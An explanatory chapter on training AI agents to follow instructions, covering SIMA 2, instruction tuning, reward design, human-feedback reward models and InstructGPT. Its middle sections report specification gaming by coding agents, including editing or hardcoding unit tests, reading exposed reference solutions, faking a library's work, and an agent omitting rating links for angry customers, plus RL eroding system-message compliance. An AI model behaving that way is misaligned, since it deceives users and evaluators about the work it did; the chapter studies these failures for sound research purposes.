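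The SIMA Team kept other games out of training. One was Minecraft, where the team tested 50 categories of task with 15 starting worlds each. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 categories, and SIMA 1 in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders. A category counts even if the agent failed in most of its worlds, so 26 out of 50 is not a 52% success rate. Gemini's pretraining data also included a lot of text about Minecraft. SIMA 2 also outperformed SIMA 1 in ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024 that the pretraining data probably covered much less.

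For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of the time on 25 ASKA tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a person new to the game, but cautions against reading much into direct comparisons. People tended to run out of time, while the agents explored badly. People also learned how a game worked within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as newcomers. The difference in learning matters more to an instructor, who will give many instructions in the same house.

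The team also ran its automatic tests on Gemini models with no gameplay training. Despite considerable work on the prompts, Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and Pro 7.0%. The team concluded that models do not become skilled at acting in such worlds through pretraining on text and images, and need explicit training.

General models have improved a great deal since then. In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt missions from Grand Theft Auto V as 150 short tasks and tested six general-purpose models on them. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, working from screenshots with a keyboard and mouse, completed 66.4% of the tasks when the instruction came as text. It completed 70.9% when the instruction appeared only in the first screenshot and software compressed the history of play. People averaged 89.8%. The tasks differ from SIMA's, and the 3D world pauses while the model thinks, so it doesn't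 need to react quickly. Even so, the best model escaped its pursuers in only 25% of the evasion tasks, compared with 81% for people.

In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) suggest that the improvement comes from training general models to operate ordinary software by looking at a screen, clicking and typing, skills that may carry over to physical settings. The researchers entered Gemini Flash models in four competitions on navigation and on picking out objects in 3D scenes and videos. The models placed first, second, third and sixth without being tuned for any of the competitions, though the researchers had built software for each one that did part of the work, such as tracing the outline of an object once the model had clicked on it. If they are right, the SIMA Team was correct that acting takes training, but much of that training can happen on a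 desktop.

Specialised training also weakened some of the model's other abilities. After both stages, SIMA 2 scored 15.4% lower on a test of competition mathematics than the same Gemini model without SIMA training, 19.5% lower on hard science questions and 8.4% lower on programming. These are relative falls, so a model that had answered 60% of the science questions correctly would now answer about 48% correctly. The team calls the losses modest, and they are small compared with the complete loss of conversational ability that other researchers have reported after training on actions alone. Someone who asked the agent for help with science might still notice the difference.

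SIMA 2 has no announced successor. In August 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented it as Google DeepMind's current agent of this kind. It also described new research in EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one world. The research will begin in an offline copy of the game and is meant to study memory, planning over weeks or months, and learning new skills without losing old ones. SIMA 2 has only a short memory and struggles with very long tasks.

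### Instruction tuning in language models

Language models that act through software need similar training, even though their pretraining text contains many instructions. After pretraining alone, a model continues the text it is given. Given "List three uses for a ladle", it may add "List three uses for a whisk", because the two lines could appear together on a worksheet.

Developers correct this with supervised instruction tuning, in which they collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. They use the same imitation loss as before, with the next piece of text as the action. Two early examples, FLAN and T0, appeared in 2021. Their developers tuned them on many tasks phrased as instructions, and the models then did better on tasks they had not been tuned on. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (Kumar, 2026) reports that tuned models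 sometimes matched or beat larger models without this training.

Training on many tasks may have helped because it kept the model from learning just one response. If every training example asks for a summary, the model can learn to summarise whatever it receives and ignore the request. If the same news article appears with requests to summarise it, translate it and list the people in it, the model has to use the instruction to predict the right response. It learns to do this for requests outside the training set too. The model has usually learned skills such as translation in pretraining, so it need not learn them from the tuning examples.

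People seem to need much less training to act on instructions. Adults can often do an unfamiliar task correctly on the first try after hearing or reading how to do it, while macaques may need many trials to learn a simple link between a signal and a response. Kumar hypothesizes that evolution gave people a bias toward treating language as a guide to action, and that this bias serves the same purpose as instruction tuning in a model. The paper presents no new experiments.

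Kumar draws evidence from comparisons between species. In one experiment, children copied every step an adult had shown them, including pointless ones that chimpanzees skipped. Dogs follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, and puppies do better than wolf pups of a similar age, so selection can evidently produce a readiness to follow human signals. But copying an action and following a pointed finger are both very different from carrying out a spoken recipe. Adults have also had years of practice with parents and teachers, so we cannot tell from their skill alone how much of it they inherited. Kumar suggests testing toddlers on new tasks and tracking how their ability to follow instructions grows alongside their language. Kumar also predicts that briefly disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while someone hears an instruction should impair their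 performance on new tasks but not on well-practised ones.

In 2015, Mikolov and colleagues set the standard that a machine should learn from communication about as fast as a person with similar prior knowledge. If the hypothesis is right and people inherit a readiness to act on words, a machine with the same knowledge would still lack that readiness, and its designers would have to supply it through training.

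### When later training weakens obedience

A later stage of training can weaken what a model learned in an earlier one. Developers now commonly follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps using tools such as a code editor. Before any particular request, a model receives a system message containing standing instructions, which might forbid certain tools, require a particular output format or tell the model to adopt a persona. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-model company Poolside, reports that reinforcement learning tended to make the models worse at following such constraints unless earlier training had dealt with them explicitly.

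The reward helps explain this. In Poolside's training, an attempt at a coding task earns 1 if the finished code passes the project's tests and 0 if it fails, with small penalties for faults such as malformed commands. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent obeys the system message.

The training method compares several attempts at the same task. Apart from an adjustment for length, each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the others, and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. Suppose the system message forbids editing a certain file, and the model makes four attempts:

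| Attempt | Respects the rule | Passes the tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1 − 2/3 = +1/3 |
| B | Yes | No | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| C | No | Yes | 1 − 2/3 = +1/3 |
| D | No | Yes | 1 − 2/3 = +1/3 |

The obedient attempts total −2/3 and the disobedient ones +2/3, so training pushes the model toward editing the file. A household robot would likewise learn to disobey if its owner had told it to stay out of the study, but the shortest way to the kitchen led through the study and the reward depended only on whether the cup arrived in time.

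Some violations do reduce the reward. Poolside found that, without explicit training on constraints, over half of agentic tasks earned no reward because the model broke a rule in the system message before any coding work was evaluated. Since the reward has no separate check for such rules, these violations presumably also made the attempt fail, as using the wrong output format would. Reinforcement learning can correct such violations, but the reward gives the model no incentive to keep following a rule that doesn't affect the test results.

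To address this, Poolside adds examples to the imitation stage before reinforcement learning. A program writes extra requirements to suit each coding task and appends them to the system message. Another model solves the task while meeting the requirements, and the Laguna models learn from a recording of its work. Each task appears with several sets of requirements, so the same task calls for different behaviour depending on the message.

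To measure the effect, Poolside built a judge, a language model that splits a system message into separate requirements and checks the agent's work against each one. The company compared the judge's verdicts with people's. It then added requirements to a standard set of coding problems and tracked both the share of problems solved and how well the model followed the requirements. Adjusting the added data improved results on this modified test and also raised the share of problems solved. The Laguna report gives no figures for the original loss or the improvement, and it is one developer's account of its own models. It supports the view that the problem exists and that better data helps, but it cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere.

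Ordinary results from reinforcement learning do not show whether an agent follows all of its user's instructions. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train what they call a general instruction-following agent, and its average reward on tasks kept out of training rose from 51.9% to 70.2%. That reward measures only whether the agent did the task, so an agent could earn all of it while disregarding every other condition its user had set.

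## Where a scripted reward departs from intent

For a scripted reward to make an agent respect an instructor's conditions, designers have to turn each condition into something a program can check. This is hard even for a short instruction such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks". *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) uses this example. Its agent picks up and moves coloured blocks on a small grid, in a simulated world named after SHRDLU.

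### Writing a check for one instruction

Suppose the grid is five by five and holds four red blocks and four blue ones. The designer defines an L as three red blocks in a row, with the fourth beside one end to form a corner.

The simplest check stores a picture of one correct grid and rewards the agent for matching it, much as the Teacher in the 2015 proposal compared each response with stored answers. But an L can face eight ways, counting mirror images, and each version fits in 12 places on the grid, which makes 96 correct positions for the red blocks. For each of these, the blue blocks can be arranged in the remaining 21 cells in 5,985 ways, so the stored picture is one of 574,560 correct grids. An agent that builds any other correct grid earns no reward. Bahdanau and colleagues used 36 instructions of this kind, which together had 390 million correct end states.

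A looser check might require only that the four red blocks connect and exactly span a box of two cells by three. It accepts every L, but half the arrangements it accepts are T-shapes or zigzags. An agent trained on this reward has no reason to prefer an L.

A more careful designer can test for the exact shape, but must still settle questions that the instruction left open, such as whether a mirror-image L counts, or one made of five blocks. Bahdanau and colleagues had the same problem with "above", since it was unclear whether a block in the top right corner is above one in the bottom left. They decided, arbitrarily by their own account, to count only the cell immediately above. Someone who later uses "above" in an instruction to the agent may mean something else.

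None of these checks protects the blue blocks. If they belong to something another person is building, the instructor surely wants the agent to leave them alone, yet an agent that scatters them still earns full reward for its L. Withholding the reward whenever a blue block moves could be too strict, because a blue block may be in the way and the instructor might be happy for the agent to move it. Extra blocks made a large difference in the 2018 experiments, which used a learned reward model instead of a script for such shapes. The agent built the right arrangement 92% of the time when the grid held only the blocks it needed, but 24% of the time when the grid also held four blocks of another colour. To protect the blue blocks sensibly, the designer would have to write a script that specifies when moving one is reasonable, and would have to foresee every other condition of this kind.

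### Repairs to SIMA 2's tests

A check also has to test for success at the right moment. If it gives the reward as soon as an L appears, an agent can earn it by shuffling red blocks until they happen to form one. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team had a similar problem when testing its game-playing agents. Commercial games rarely let outside programs read their internal state, so many of the team's checks detect text on the screen, such as a success message. A check could count a success the first time it detected the text. *SIMA 2* describes how the team made these checks stricter.

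Where it made sense for the task, the text now had to stay on the screen for several seconds. This excludes an agent that flicks past the right menu while pressing keys. But the check still doesn't show how the agent reached that screen, and text that appears for some other reason still counts.

For some tasks, the team also limited how many actions the agent could take after finishing. An agent building an L from blocks would fail if it kept rearranging them past that limit. This tests whether the agent recognises that it has finished, which matters to an instructor waiting to give the next instruction. The limit doesn't cover earlier actions, so an agent could still satisfy it by scattering the blue blocks, finishing the L and then standing still.

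SIMA 1 scored lower on the revised tests than on the originals, though the team had also added many new tasks. The repairs made the checks stricter, but a program could still check only on-screen text, pixel colours and the agent's own key presses and mouse movements. If a game displays no message when the agent builds an L, a person has to watch the video to judge whether it succeeded.

### Specification gaming

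Flaws in a check become more serious when the check supplies the reward, because training then strengthens behaviour that exploits them. Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the working definition of an action that the developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on the evaluation.

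In the classic case, from 2016, an agent playing a boat-racing game spun its boat in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*). For most human players, collecting power-ups is part of racing well. The agent's reward depended on collecting them, so it had no reason to race.

Specification gaming can also occur in ordinary office work. In one test from the 2026 paper, a language model acts as a customer service agent and is told to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The model can raise its average rating by leaving out the link when a customer is angry. The test compares how often the model omits the link for angry customers and for friendly ones.

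### Coding agents and unit tests

The best measurements come from coding agents, whose reward often depends on unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check the result. Because the tests cover only some inputs, an agent can pass them without solving the problem, for instance by writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers. If it has access to the tests, it can also edit them.

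To measure how often agents take such shortcuts, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. For example, if the description implies that a function should return 4, the changed test might require 5. They told agents to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by violating the description. For the block-builder, this would be like asking for an L and rewarding a straight line.

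One set had 349 tasks based on real bug reports from open-source projects. When the tests contained one wrong expected value, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks. In a second version, the tests demanded two incompatible results, such as both 4 and 5, and it still passed 54%. On 103 self-contained programming problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. An agent that finds a single wrong value might take it for a correction to the description, but that explanation is much weaker when the tests contradict each other.

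Some changes to the set-up greatly reduced cheating. On the self-contained problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest. On the bug reports with contradictory tests, letting agents stop and flag the task for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, though it reduced cheating much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but left the other shortcuts open.

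*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models on ordinary tasks that agents can solve honestly. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, had language models judge 3,810 runs that had already passed. The judges confirmed a violation only if they had evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the evaluation in a way relevant to its grade. In many cases, the agent had found a reference solution that the set-up had left accessible. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31 of these, and the judges' verdicts matched theirs on all 31. The table gives the results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks.

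| Developer | Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rise is consistent with more capable agents finding more of the flaws in a check. The fall is harder to interpret, because a model that stops exploiting a task may be failing it, which removes the task from the comparison. This explains little of the fall for Anthropic's models, since Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. But the runs also differed in how much of the project's history and the internet the agents could reach, so Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment.

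The researchers also repaired three tasks. The usual way to test a repair is to replay the recorded exploit and check that it fails. In one task the replay failed, but one of seven fresh attempts still read the protected material because a second copy remained elsewhere. After the researchers removed that copy, no further attempt reached the material. Designers therefore need to let agents make fresh attempts at a repaired task, and even then the results cover only the agents and attempts tested.

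### Requirements that the tests leave out

An agent can also pass sound tests and still deliver the wrong thing. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework. The instructions called for a library of reusable parts. A library does nothing visible until a page uses it, so the 222 tests operated a demonstration page. A correct library with a page that used it would pass every test.

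In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 12 other runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked. One never did, and scored 161. The other 11 scored 221 or 222, but in seven of these the demonstration page did some of the tested work itself, while the library's code for that work was unused or missing. One run had no library at all. To confirm that the page was doing the work, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns. In one run all 29 resizing tests still passed, whereas in another, whose page used the library, 12 failed.

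In half of the runs with tests, the instructions warned that the tests were an aid and not the goal. All three Claude runs with that warning used their libraries properly, but both GPT runs that had the warning and ran the tests did not. With 18 runs on a single task, the study can't show how common the problem is. Ma and colleagues do not call it reward hacking, because the tests were accurate for what they covered. The behavior does fit the two-part definition, since the result scored highly and the user did not want it. The missing library is like the scattered blue blocks, except that here the instructor stated the condition and only the check left it out.

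*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap in 30 larger projects, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of each feature separately, such as joining two database tables or grouping rows. Hidden tests combined the features, as the written specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden scores grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in that gap.

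Zhao and colleagues treat the whole difference as reward hacking. Some of it clearly is, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. But an agent that makes an honest mistake when combining two features produces the same difference. The difference was larger for weaker models, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary bugs. It is better evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of the work than that agents deliberately exploit the tests.

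### Tests that reject correct work

Unit tests can also be too strict, like the stored picture of a single L. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a bug report about a date form that crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The hidden test required the repaired form to return exactly "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentioned. A fix that returned whatever the user had typed, as the form already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

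Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to look for overly strict tests and counted a task only if both models flagged it. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the source of *ImpossibleBench*'s bug reports, and 35% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the rest.

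The researchers then had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 failed fixes, of which 61% now passed. Some of these may have passed because the new tests were too loose. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. The original tests also pass some wrong fixes. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project that wrote stronger tests for the same collection and rejected about 20% of the fixes that had passed. If designers used such tests as a reward, an agent would lose reward for some correct fixes, earn it for some wrong ones, and learn to guess the test writer's habits.

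### When a proxy reward is safe to maximise

Better checks reduce these errors, but theory suggests that designers can rarely rule them out. Skalse and colleagues compare a true reward, which captures everything the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the designer actually writes. J stands for the total reward a policy earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

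J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the owner can lose at most 1 from the kitchen being left out, and any gain in the proxy score is worth at least that much.

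The guarantee no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen, cleans the attic nine times in ten and never cleans the bedroom. The proxy score averages 0.9 and the true value 1.9. If the robot switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy score rises to 1 and the true value falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every policy is available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy does not avoid this problem. If the set of policies is finite, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the proof starts from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have as a program.

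The theorem does not show that training will find a harmful policy. The robot that sometimes skips the attic could raise its proxy score just as well by cleaning the attic every time and still doing the kitchen. The definition is also so strict that a dishwashing reward would be hackable if some behaviour solved climate change but left the dishes dirty, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to discover that behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, in which hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse, by the true reward, than a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. Designers can use the newer definition only if they have some way to measure the true outcome.

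### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Even a designer who knows exactly which behaviour is acceptable may be unable to write a reward for it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no Markov reward, the standard kind, which depends only on the current situation and action (and perhaps the next situation). One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the situation consists only of the agent's position.

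A smaller version shows why. An agent passes two junctions and should turn the same way at both. Say the first junction pays a for left and b for right, and the second pays c for left and d for right. The routes then earn:

| Route | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | a + c |
| Right, right | Yes | b + d |
| Left, right | No | a + d |
| Right, left | No | b + c |

The two acceptable routes together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of numbers can make each acceptable route earn more than either unacceptable one.

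The result depends on what counts as the situation. If the agent's situation at the second junction includes the direction of its first turn, the designer can give a reward of 1 for repeating it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel's group later resolved a counterexample of this sort with a simple procedure for constructing situations. The same remedy works for blocks. No Markov reward can express "Put back any blue block you move" if the blocks start in different places each time and the script has access only to the current grid. A script that also stores the starting grid can check whether the blue blocks are back where they started.

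The theorem also does not show that most useful tasks cannot be expressed as rewards. As *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out, Abel and colleagues gave a counterexample for each type of task they considered but did not work out exactly which tasks a reward can express. They also gave an efficient method that finds a suitable reward in any finite environment, or reports that none exists. But the method needs a statement of which behaviours are acceptable, and nobody has such a statement for laying a table well. They proved, too, that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a reward designed for one house may not suit the next.

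*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) also discusses five conditions that an instructor's preferences must meet for a Markov reward to capture them. One is that the instructor can compare any two outcomes. An owner may have no view on whether a chipped heirloom plate is worse than a late dinner, but whoever writes the reward has to assign a number to each.

### Where scripts remain the better choice

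Designers keep using scripted rewards because they are exact and repeatable, and because a computer can run each check millions of times once someone has written it by hand. Human raters do not always agree, as the SIMA Team found, and no group of them could have scored every step of AdA's training.

When a script always gives the same work the same score, its faults are also easier to find and fix. Aggarwal and Hu could regrade thousands of old fixes without rerunning any agents. Scripts also help test the reward models that might replace them. For simple spatial instructions, such as putting a red circle above a blue square, Bahdanau and colleagues wrote a script to check their reward model and found that its accuracy reached 99.5%. For shapes such as an L, they chose not to write a script, so they inspected 200 attempts by eye.

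Scripts are the better choice when a program can recognise everything the instructor cares about. Winning at Go and adding nine-digit numbers are examples, because the rules define success completely and the agent has nothing else to damage. Scripts also suit the parts of a larger task that a program can measure. For the household robot, a script could check that there are two plates, nothing is broken and the laptop is not on the stove, but not whether the owner would be pleased to seat a guest at that table.

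## Learning to judge success from human feedback

The owner of a household robot can judge whether a table is laid well even if they can't lay one well themselves. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares such a person to a sports coach, who gives professional athletes useful feedback but could not perform at their level.

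Since no owner will judge every training attempt, designers use a reward model to make a small number of judgements go further. It is a learned model that predicts how people would judge an outcome, and its predictions replace the scripted reward. The process usually runs as follows:

1. The agent makes some attempts, and the designers record the outcomes.
2. People judge a small sample of them.
3. The designers fit the reward model to those judgements.
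4. The agent trains on the reward model's predictions, for as many attempts as it needs.
5. As the agent's behaviour changes, people judge fresh outcomes and the designers update the reward model.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reward modeling as separating what the agent should achieve from how to achieve it. People teach the reward model what they want, and the agent works out by trial and error how to do it.

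### Learning from examples of the goal

Bahdanau and colleagues trained their block-building agent with AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). Its reward model learns from a collection of finished grids, each paired with an instruction it satisfies, so nobody has to show the agent which moves to make. In the experiments a program generated these grids, but people could supply them by finding or labelling images.

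The collection contains only successes, so a model trained on nothing else could approve every grid. AGILE takes its failures from the agent. It stores the grids that the agent produces while working on an instruction and labels them all as failures. The reward model is a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the agent's grids from the examples. Training reduces

loss = average of −log D(c, g) over the examples + average of −log(1 − D(c, s)) over the agent's grids

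D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a grid satisfies instruction c, g is an example grid, and s is one of the agent's grids. The agent earns a reward of 1 when D is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Both networks train at the same time. If the agent finds a wrong grid that the discriminator accepts, that grid becomes another example of failure, and the discriminator can learn to reject it.

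Labelling everything the agent does as a failure works for a beginner, but not for an agent that often succeeds. Suppose the agent has learned to build an L and always builds it in the same corner. That grid might make up 10% of the agent's stored grids but only 1% of the examples. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of each, so the grid is labelled a failure ten times for every time it is labelled a success. The discriminator should then give the grid a 1/11, or 9%, probability of being a success, and the agent stops earning reward for a correct L. Such false negatives become more common as the agent improves, which makes the reward model worse and, in turn, the agent.

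Some of the agent's grids may have been successes, so Bahdanau and colleagues ranked them by the discriminator's score, discarded the top 75%, and used only the remaining 25% as failures. When they kept a larger share, the agent learned faster at first but its performance deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. The filter can also discard wrong grids that the discriminator scores highly, so those errors may go uncorrected.

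The researchers tested AGILE on 990 spatial instructions for which they had also written a scripted reward. The AGILE agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, including on instructions held out of training. It learned more easily than an agent trained on the scripted reward alone, perhaps because the reward model at first rewarded some near misses. An agent that was trained on the scripted reward and also learned to predict it reached 99.9%.

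The reward model was still useful after the environment changed. Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable, and the agent's success rate on instructions involving a red square fell from 98% to 52%. When they trained the agent further without updating the reward model, success rose to 69.3%. The meaning of "above" had not changed, so the reward model could still detect when one object was above another while the agent looked for new ways to arrange them.

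But AGILE needs many examples. With 8,000 examples, the agent succeeded about 60% of the time, and the best results required about 130,000. A person labelling one image every ten seconds would need nine 40-hour weeks to supply that many.

### Learning from comparisons

A picture of the final state cannot define a task such as a backflip, where the movement matters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The researchers asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

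To turn these choices into a reward, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the Elo rating system in chess. The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip, and the clip's score r is the sum. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or 73%. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 6.2 and 5.2 would also give 73%.

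People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is much better than the other. The researchers therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% and keeps a single careless answer from causing a very large loss.

In simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons came close to agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Agents improved in most of the games, but the Q*bert agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The judging took between half an hour and five hours per task.

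The method also worked on a task with no scripted reward. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, so this result does not show how well other people could teach the same behaviour.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents learned strange behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. Collecting new comparisons during training lets people correct such behaviour once it appears.

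The reward model also learns little from comparisons if the agent explores badly and all its clips look alike. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) addressed this by combining comparisons with demonstrations.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used comparisons to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors. They first tuned the language model GPT-3 by imitation, using about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The researchers then used these rankings and the Bradley-Terry formula to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers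 that training adjusts).

The researchers then trained the language model by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. For prompt x and answer y, the main part of the objective was to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )

The first term is the reward model's score. The second penalises the new policy for moving away from the policy learned by imitation, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as before, the penalty is 2.3β.

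Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They also preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 instruction collections, in 78% and 79% of comparisons respectively. Those collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can grade easily, but more than half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

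The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. The models had therefore learned preferences that the contractors shared. But the contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors might have guessed wrong.

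### Grading against a written rubric

A large pretrained model can now do much of the judging if people give it a rubric, which is a list of criteria. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's Gemini model watched a video of each attempt at a game task and scored the attempt from 0 to 100. The rubric covered several aspects of performance, including whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success.

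The SIMA Team checked the grader against a small set of attempts that people had compared in pairs, and adjusted the rubric until Gemini's scores matched the human preferences. Gemini could then grade new tasks without further human judgements.

The team then had the agent teach itself in ASKA, a game it had not trained on. The agent attempted a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, and trained on its attempts and Gemini's scores for them. At first it succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game.

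Gemini supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the agent may partly have learned what Gemini scores highly. In a further experiment, Gemini also chose the practice tasks, concentrating on the agent's weaker skills. People then instructed the agent to work its way through the game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence of improvement because building a shelter is an event in the game and doesn't depend on Gemini's scoring.

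The team repeated the process in realistic city scenes generated by another model, Genie 3. Scores also rose on most test tasks in natural landscapes where the agent had not practised. Gemini again did the scoring.

For language models, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each question its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. In one version, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

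reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. A rubric for laying the table might have these criteria:

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Reward if only this one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete places | Essential | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Clean plates | Essential | 1.0 | 0.69 |
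| Laptop kept off the stove | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Folded napkins | Optional | 0.3 | 0.91 |

With these weights, a robot that puts the laptop on the stove scores higher than one that leaves the plates dirty, though most owners would prefer the dirty plates. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle. They got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10.

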